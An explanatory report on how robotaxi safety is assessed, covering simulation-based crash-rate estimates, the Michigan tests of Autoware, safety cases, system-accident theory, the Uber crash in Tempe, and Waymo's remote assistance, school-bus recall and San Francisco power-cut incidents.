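crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × crashᵢ

Here crashᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the simulator selects what to alter. At each moment it scores each nearby car's possible moves by how likely a human driver is to make them and how likely they are to cause a crash. It then makes the dangerous moves of the highest-scoring car more likely, while the other cars behave normally.

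The result is unbiased only in the sense that, averaged over many runs, it matches what the ordinary simulation would have given, including any mistakes in that simulation. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate. The simulator also uses a model of human driving to identify which moves are dangerous. An ADS might fail in a situation that a human handles easily, and this model would not flag that situation as one to simulate more often.

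### The Michigan tests of 2026

In October 2026, Liu's team published a two-part safety assessment that uses this method. It is intended for outside testers who know nothing about a car's internal design. The first part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills. For each skill, the testers use recordings of human drivers to generate cases of low, medium and high difficulty, leaving out trivial cases and ones in which no car could avoid a crash. They run every case three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides even once. In the second part, the testers estimate the car's crash rate by having it drive whole laps in simulated traffic, with the rare dangers made more frequent.

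The results for Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system, appear in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. These are some of them:

| Skill | Test cases | Ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Yielding to a person on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
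| Responding to a car that cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Responding to a car that merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Responding to an oncoming car that strays into its lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Responding to a person who crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

In about 3,500 laps of the second test, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about one every 330 miles. That is roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test included collisions below 5 mph, many of which would never appear in official records of human crashes, but this could explain only a small part of the difference.

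The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that had edged in, and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it. In another case, it stopped in the middle of an intersection because its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

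These results concern only Autoware's decisions. The testers bypassed its perception system and gave it the true position of every object, so perception errors can't explain its failure to avoid pedestrians. It might have done worse with real sensors. The results also aren't evidence about Waymo's software, which the team did not test and which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may well be better.

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, on a track. It passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning dummy car and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Ten passes are encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

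In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) studied the perception errors that the Michigan simulations left out. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and falsified what the car perceived in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Gradual errors in distance along a line brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Such tests identify which errors are dangerous, but to estimate a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often real sensors make each error.

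### One hazard from claim to evidence

A safety case combines all this in a structured argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that test reports alone are not enough. The company has to break its main claim into smaller ones, explain why they together establish the main claim, and link each to evidence and to the conditions in which it holds.

Waymo has published the outline of its approach. It considers hazards in three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the approach as layered, credible and dynamic. "Credible" refers to a review of the arguments and evidence that Waymo calls a Case Credibility Assessment, and "dynamic" means that the company keeps updating the case after release. An invented case for a stopped car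 in the robotaxi's lane, organised in Waymo's three layers, might look like this:

| Layer | Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No single fault prevents braking | Fault tree; tests that disable one controller | Both controllers use the same power supply |
| Behaviour | The ADS detects the stopped car and brakes in time | Recorded encounters, simulation, track tests | Camera and lidar miss the same cars |
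| Operation | Sensors and tyres stay as good as they were in the tests | Depot inspections, monitoring of late braking | Staff skip the lens cleaning on busy nights |

The main claim is that the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk of hitting a stopped car on dry or wet city streets with limits up to 30 mph. To test the behavioural part, the company needs to set a maximum crash rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives the accident rate of an average German driver as one per 100,000 hours. Suppose the company allows a tenth of that rate for crashes into stopped cars, or one per million hours. If the robotaxi meets ten stopped cars an hour and hits every one it overlooks, it can overlook no more than one in 10 million.

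Popov and colleagues' model allows more misses, because an overlooked hazard may resolve itself or the car may detect it late but still in time. Even so, showing a rate of one in 10 million directly would take about 30 million encounters without a miss. The company therefore bases its argument on redundancy. If camera and lidar can each trigger the brakes and their misses are independent, each can miss up to about one stopped car in 3,200. Showing that rate takes only about 10,000 encounters per sensor.

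The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the two sensors miss cars independently, and an assessor should examine that assumption first. If 1% of the misses have a shared cause, the car overlooks about 32 times as many stopped cars as the target allows. The evidence therefore has to include a search for shared causes, such as low sun on a wet road or a white lorry across the lane, and tests of both sensors in those conditions.

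A company can also overstate its evidence by counting each camera image as a separate test. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after missing it in nine consecutive camera images, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one image in ten at random, the chance of fourteen misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. But whatever hides the car in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the true risk could be vastly higher. For the same reason, 10,000 images of 50 stopped cars are closer to 50 tests than to 10,000. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore treats a whole recorded sequence as one test unless someone shows that its images are independent.

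Finally, the company has to check the claim after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring whether the cars still meet the measures managers based their approval on. A rise in late braking for stopped cars would be a sign that the original estimate was wrong, well before a crash.

A full safety case repeats this exercise for every significant hazard. It can give engineers good reasons to believe that a car is ready for a cautious start. It seems much less able to make them 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, because a shared cause of failure with a probability of a fraction of 1% can invalidate the calculation for a single hazard.

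### Doubts about evidence from before release

Critics doubt that simulated streets are realistic enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the sensor readings and in how human drivers behave over long periods. Their simulator closely reproduced Michigan's crash rate, with 2.93 crashes per million miles against 3.00 in reality. But they had adjusted how often simulated drivers overlook other cars until the crashes matched official statistics, so the close match partly reflects that adjustment.

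Realism matters less for finding faults than for proving safety. Developers can check a fault that appears in simulation, as Autoware's developers did with the roundabout, so slight errors in the simulated traffic don't matter much. A simulator whose crash rates are off by a factor of two could still show that a car crashing 1,000 times as often as human drivers is unsafe, but it couldn't show that a car is 20% safer than they are.

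Situations that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. A random simulation can combine familiar elements in surprising ways, but it won't produce a flooded underpass if it doesn't include water. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good can be used to estimate roughly how often new kinds of event will occur. If engineers have logged 10,000 odd events and 200 of them are the only one of their kind in the log, the chance that the next odd event will be of a new kind is about 2%. A fleet that met 500 odd events a day would then see about ten new kinds daily. Most would be harmless, but engineers couldn't tell from the log which ones.

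This is a strong argument for continuing to test on real roads. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing road testing and found gaps or serious shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace it. Defenders of early deployment can answer that a small fleet in a limited area will meet new situations at a tolerable rate, and that the company can then add them to its simulator. That is sensible if the company notices these situations and nobody is killed the first time a car meets one.

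Safety cases are also open to bias, because the people who write them usually work for the company that wants to launch and can always find another test that supports the claim. A workshop report, *SCAV'18* (2018), notes that safety cases typically record the judgement of expert committees and offer "no guarantee". *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that risk estimates vary with the engineers' experience, and recommends adding a second argument to show why the process that produced the safety argument should be trusted. Waymo's credibility review has a similar purpose. A more direct remedy is to have outsiders look for flaws in the case, starting with a column like the last one in the stopped-car table.

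Outsiders can only do that if they can see the case. Liu and colleagues found that Waymo, Cruise and Aurora had disclosed some of their methods, but that the details of their testing were largely inaccessible. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, since the details could help competitors, and a developer that knew the exact test cases could tune its software to pass them. The Michigan method guards against such tuning by randomising the traffic on every lap. It requires the software or the car, but not access to the software's inner workings. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it on a track, but Waymo doesn't sell its cars, so testing one independently would require the company's cooperation or an order from a regulator.

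## Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Most of the evidence a company has before launch is about the car. Engineers and sociologists who study accidents argue that even perfect evidence of the car's reliability would not show that a robotaxi service is safe. In their view, harm often comes from interactions in which each part does its job, and the parts of the service include people and organisations.

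### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, illustrates the first premise in her book *Engineering a Safer World* with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and making either more dependable would not have saved the craft. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The mass stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan was another, if the published account is right.

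Software that switches off the engines in mid-air is faulty in any ordinary sense, but the fault only becomes visible to someone who considers the legs and the software together. An engineer who checked the software against its own requirements would have passed it. Reliability testing can catch the problem only if someone has first specified the software's job correctly, and that takes knowledge of the whole spacecraft.

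A system can also be safe even though its parts are unreliable. Designers can arrange for a part to fail harmlessly, and operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the situation. Reliability and safety can even conflict. Leveson's example is a stronger pressure tank, which bursts less often but may do more damage when it does.

To support the second premise, her book recounts the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship was not on its usual route, and the loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach its upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The first officer normally stayed on deck until a crewman had closed the bow doors, but that day he left early to keep to the timetable, as was common practice. The ferry sailed with its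 doors open, and 193 people died. The danger came from the port, the timetable and the crew's habits as well as the ship, so an inspection of the hull and engines would not have revealed it.

Even a few such accidents show that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system, though parts that fail often can make one dangerous.

### Can design prevent them?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Carl Macrae summarises it in a paper on the Uber crash, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). In Perrow's theory, two properties make a system prone to catastrophe. One is interactive complexity, where many parts affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. The other is tight coupling, where the parts depend on each other so closely that a failure spreads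 before anyone can stop it. Perrow thought that a system with both would eventually have a disaster, however careful its operators were. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interactions.

Leveson agrees that engineers are building systems too complex for them to understand fully, but she thinks better design can control the danger. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. Designers start by setting constraints on what the system may do, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. A controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a model of the current state of whatever it controls and updates that model from feedback. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, for example because missing feedback has made the controller's model wrong. The same analysis applies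 to a manager supervising staff or a regulator supervising a company.

In Leveson's account, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the constraints, whereas the traditional definition combines the probability of harm with its severity. Her definition is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for calculating whether a robotaxi is 20% safer than a human driver. She writes that scientific comparisons between her tools and the older ones are only beginning.

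*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) applies similar ideas to cars. It criticises ISO 26262 for assuming that the specification is safe, and adds that a driverless car must itself detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for. Otherwise it might, for instance, classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic and drive through it.

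They would therefore write constraints like those on Koopman's list into the definition of acceptable safety. A "loss" would include harm to society, such as a delayed fire engine, and "risk" would cover patterns of losses as well as single events. One possible constraint is that a robotaxi must leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever the software calculates about the chance of a collision. Another is that it should avoid a street where a robotaxi ahead is stuck.

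These theories lead to different remedies. If Perrow is right, some systems should not exist in their present form, and the best remedy is to make them simpler or more loosely connected. Leveson wants engineers to analyse hazards, including those that management creates, from the start of the design. Koopman and Widen doubt that a car company has the resources to analyse every hazard in the city around its cars, so they prefer outsiders to impose simple rules on the cars' behaviour. Their proposal does not cover the safety of the organisation itself, which is a large omission for a robotaxi service, as the best-documented fatal crash shows.

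### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had an operator in the driver's seat, so this was not a driverless crash. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers subjects from the software to state policy.

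The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane or staying still |
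| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

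The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but a rule then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this rule because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the car gave her no warning when the second began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

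Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself, because a separate limit controlled how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking 1.2 seconds before the crash would still have left an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph under that limit, or a little over 20 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted afterward. Each rule made the other's effect worse, which an engineer who reviewed only one of them could have missed.

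The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. This supports Perrow's warning that an extra safety device creates extra interactions. After the crash, however, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide when each system would take priority. The problem could have been solved before the crash, which fits Leveson's view better than Perrow's.

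The operator was supposed to prevent a crash if the automated system failed. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash.

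The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also noted that people are consistently bad at watching for failures in automation and get worse as failures become rarer. A company that relies on such monitoring therefore needs to check that it is happening. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, so those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management.

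Uber's training taught operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they routinely encountered them. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software didn't account for it. This counts against calling the crash a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense, because predicting it didn't require unusual foresight.

Arizona required no safety application from companies that tested with a person in the car. Companies testing empty cars had to submit a written statement that they met a few basic requirements, but Uber had an operator on board, so it filed nothing. Federal regulators invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

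The road and Herzberg's own actions also contributed to the crash. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgement.

Leveson's idea of control connects these levels, because at each one the people or software in control lacked the feedback that would have corrected a mistaken assumption. The software modelled a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Uber planned on the operator watching the road, and its managers seldom checked the recordings that would have shown otherwise. Arizona had no process for finding out how Uber supervised its operators.

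The crash is an imperfect example of the argument's first premise, because the operator plainly did not do her job and the software recognised pedestrians poorly. It supports the second premise much better, since decisions about staffing and supervision removed protections that a test of the car alone would not have covered.

### Macrae's five domains of risk

Macrae used the crash to build a more general framework, sorting what had gone wrong into five domains. He analysed 48 documents, including the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism. Some of his examples rely on press reports about matters the official investigation did not cover.

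| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way failures spread between parts | Unstable classification prevented a correct prediction, which delayed braking | NTSB |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and regulation | One operator replaced two, with little monitoring | NTSB |
| Technological | The abilities and limits of the machine | Limits on emergency braking reportedly coincided with a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride | NTSB and press |
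| Epistemic | Gaps in what the company knows | Serious near misses reportedly went unreviewed for days | Press |
| Cultural | Shared beliefs, habits and pressures | Staff reportedly had no authority to halt testing over a safety concern | Press |

The framework is most useful for following a problem from one domain to another. According to the press reports that Macrae cites, Uber's managers wanted to increase the number of autonomous miles, a popular public measure of progress. That cultural pressure reportedly contributed to an organisational change, the decision to put one operator in each car. The car's safety then depended even more on one person's attention.

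Macrae's framework is a weak basis for predicting accidents, because all 24 patterns in its five domains were drawn from a single crash after it had happened. He did not compare Uber with companies that had no fatal crash, and some of those may have shown many of the same patterns. He calls the framework provisional. It gives investigators and regulators a sensible list of questions, but they can't use it to estimate how much each answer changes the risk.

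### Does the crash rate already measure everything?

A defender of robotaxis can accept all of this history and still ask what the theory adds, because a fleet's crash rate already covers the whole system. Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with real depots, remote staff, maps and roads. If a badly fitted brake or a remote worker's wrong answer caused an injury crash, that crash would be in the total, which is still 82% below the human benchmark for injury crashes. On this view, it matters little how a sociologist would judge the organisation.

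This objection is strong enough to defeat any attempt to dismiss Waymo's record merely because its service is complex and tightly coupled. Unlike component tests, a crash rate includes the effects of the organisation. A reply has to identify something the crash rate leaves out, and there are three candidates.

A crash rate reflects the conditions under which it was recorded, and Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two others, a passer-by vandalised it. In the remaining two, the Uber car hit a bent post in one case and a parked car in the other. None of these incidents indicated a danger to pedestrians, and most happened when each car had two operators.

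The defender can fairly answer that Uber's record was too short to prove anything. Its cars had covered the test route in Tempe about 50,000 times. If every trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, they drove about 560,000 miles, and human drivers would cause a death over that distance less than 1% of the time. The question now is whether the same problem affects a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

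Suppose a company with Waymo's record cut back on maintenance and its crash rates tripled. Over the next 10 million miles it would have about 20 injury crashes instead of seven. The lifetime average would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, but anyone who looked at the recent figures would notice the increase. Waymo drives 10 million miles in a few weeks, so for ordinary injuries, an up-to-date crash rate addresses most of the concern that a company's safety could change.

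Monitoring crash rates works much less well for serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. Over 68 million miles, or about four months of driving, a tripled rate would raise the expected number from 0.75 to 2.3. But even at the unchanged rate, the fleet would have two or more serious crashes about one time in six, so the company could not be sure from two crashes that anything had gone wrong. Leveson describes a similar weakness in the chemical industry, where companies often use leaks as a warning sign. She says leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

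The second candidate is a rare failure that affects many cars at once. Koopman and Widen cite a line of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco in 2023, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the phone network. They ask what would happen after an earthquake. Normal driving provides little evidence about that, and doubling the number of cars would double the miles driven without exposing the fleet to more earthquakes. If a kind of disaster has a 10% chance of happening in any year, a fleet has a 59% chance of going five years without one.

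The reply is partly right here. Analysing the system can reveal that all the cars depend on the same phone network or, as San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 showed, on working traffic lights. But it can't establish how often the network will fail or how many people would be hurt. A company can learn more by rehearsing the failure, for example by cutting the connection to a group of cars on a closed site.

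The third candidate is harm without a crash. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, mostly interference with its work. Koopman and Widen say that nobody definitively showed that the interference had harmed anyone, but each delay to a fire crew carried some risk. Crash rates include almost none of this. The defender's best answer is to count these incidents too, and cities should, but someone first has to decide which harms to count. A list of constraints like Koopman and Widen's is one way to decide.

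The reply therefore does not refute Waymo's measured advantage in ordinary crashes, at least for the roads and working arrangements that produced it. It is strongest where crashes are too rare to measure or the harm is of another kind. In those cases, theory can help a company find assumptions to check without waiting for a crash. Uber's test programme assumed that operators were watching the road, and cameras in its cars recorded whether they were. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers seldom checked the recordings but still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

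## When the car needs people and the city

Uber's test programme depended on a person in the driver's seat, while a robotaxi relies on people who assist it remotely. The robotaxi service also depends on police officers, road crews, school-bus drivers and electricity companies, none of whom work for the robotaxi company.

### How remote assistance can fail

Remote staff often do what a driver would have done. After an empty Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

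Agents also make mistakes. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars sent ten questions a day (an invented figure) and agents answered 99.9% of them correctly, they would still give about 45 wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, because the ADS keeps checking for obstacles. If an agent wrongly reports that a lane is open, the ADS can still detect a lorry blocking it. A wrong answer about what a signal means is more dangerous, because the ADS could not interpret the signal itself and so has little basis for rejecting the answer.

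If an agent's answer arrives late, it may match the pictures the agent saw but no longer be right when the car acts on it. Companies say their cars usually pull over if the connection fails altogether, but in Wuhan the cars stopped in their lanes.

If too many cars request help at once, every answer will be late. This is most likely when something goes wrong across a whole city, so a company with enough agents for an ordinary evening may have far too few in an emergency.

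### What the Senate inquiry found

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The next month, his office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that none of the seven would disclose how often remote staff step in. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the number "confidential business information" and Tesla left the question out of its reply.

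Markey treats the number of questions cars send to agents as a measure of how autonomous the cars are. By itself, it is a poor measure of safety, for much the same reason that disengagements are. A car that sends a question before entering a confusing junction may be safer than one that drives in without asking. But outsiders can't judge whether a company has enough agents unless they know how many questions arrive in a normal hour and a bad one.

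Half of Waymo's agents work overseas, some of them in the Philippines. The overseas agents need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry used overseas agents. Markey objects that traffic rules vary by country. A foreign driving test may not cover the American rules on school buses. California has required remote assistants to hold a valid licence since April 2026 but accepts foreign ones, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

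The inquiry also asked how long information takes to travel between the car and the agent:

| Company | Usual one-way delay, milliseconds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
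| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph. A car at that speed travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so Tesla's missing figure for delay matters. No research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second for Waymo's overseas staff is trivial if the car is standing still. The wait for a free agent is likely to matter far more, but the inquiry obtained no figures for it.

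Every company assured Markey that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its ADS can reject a suggestion, and Zoox wrote that its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with their actual surroundings. Markey's office doubted this because a Waymo in Austin, Texas, had followed a wrong answer and driven past a school bus.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

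Waymo had programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems around school buses until a software release dated August 20 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After that, the ADS sometimes calculated that it was blocking a school bus and drove past to clear the way. Giving way to buses and predicting traffic are both sensible functions, and the error came from their interaction. This is close to what Leveson calls a component interaction accident, though there was no collision.

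The case then unfolded over more than a year:

- **September 22, 2025.** A Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went past before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring picked this up, and engineers later identified it as the first known case.
- **October.** NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month.
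- **November 5–17.** Waymo installed a software fix on all the affected cars.
- **By November 24.** The Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were being picked up or dropped off. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.
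- **December 10.** Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the 19 cases, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases of Waymo cars passing school buses. Waymo reported no collisions.

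Waymo refused to keep its cars away during school-bus hours and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. When it announced the software recall, the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

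There is a reasonable argument for refusing to pause. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, a pause that shifted 100,000 miles of driving to humans would cause about 0.27 extra injury crashes. But much of Waymo's driving is without passengers, so humans would replace only part of it. Waymo also had less drastic options. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses.

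Incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based on video, of one in Austin on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo's automated driving system sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another human-driven vehicle passed before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

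Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans. The ADS did better than those five drivers until the agent replied. Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither seems likely, because Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences covers its overseas staff, and the car had already stood at the bus while four vehicles passed.

A single "No" was weak grounds for moving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the car's own cameras make it 90% likely that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. A "No" then lowers the odds that the signals are active from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, which still leaves a 16% chance that children are boarding. A "No" from a second agent would reduce that to about 0.4% if the two agents made their mistakes independently, but two people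 looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake. Waiting for the bus to leave takes only a minute or so, so the ADS could have stayed put whenever its own evidence contradicted the agent.

Two days later, another Waymo in Austin passed a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March".

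The reply is encouraging for Austin, where cameras on the buses record passing vehicles. It is weaker for places without cameras, and the period includes the summer holidays. The query must also separate several possible causes. The November 2025 fix stopped the ADS from treating itself as an obstruction but could not have prevented a wrong answer from Michigan.

### Are human drivers any better around school buses?

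American drivers illegally passed school buses about 39.3 million times in a year, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly 13 passes per million miles. Waymo's 19 passes in Austin would match that rate if its cars drove about 1.5 million miles there during the period when the passes occurred. The cars drove about 20 million miles there between the start of 2025 and June 2026, so they may well have driven more than 1.5 million during the period of the passes, which would put Waymo's rate below the human average.

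By contrast, Koopman cites a rough estimate that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Neither estimate is reliable. A fair comparison would divide each kind of driver's illegal passes by the number of times that kind of driver met a loading school bus, and nobody has published that count for Waymo.

Koopman also argues that a person who passed dozens of school buses would probably have lost their licence. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since its fleet drives as much as a great many people. But a software update can give the whole fleet the same fault at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025, but most of those miles were evidence about earlier releases that didn't have this fault. The change would not have shown up in a crash count, because nobody was hit.

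### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a question to remote staff before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Questions spiked, the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

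Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the Assembly's figure is a count of stops. One car could stop several times, and Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds.

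People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

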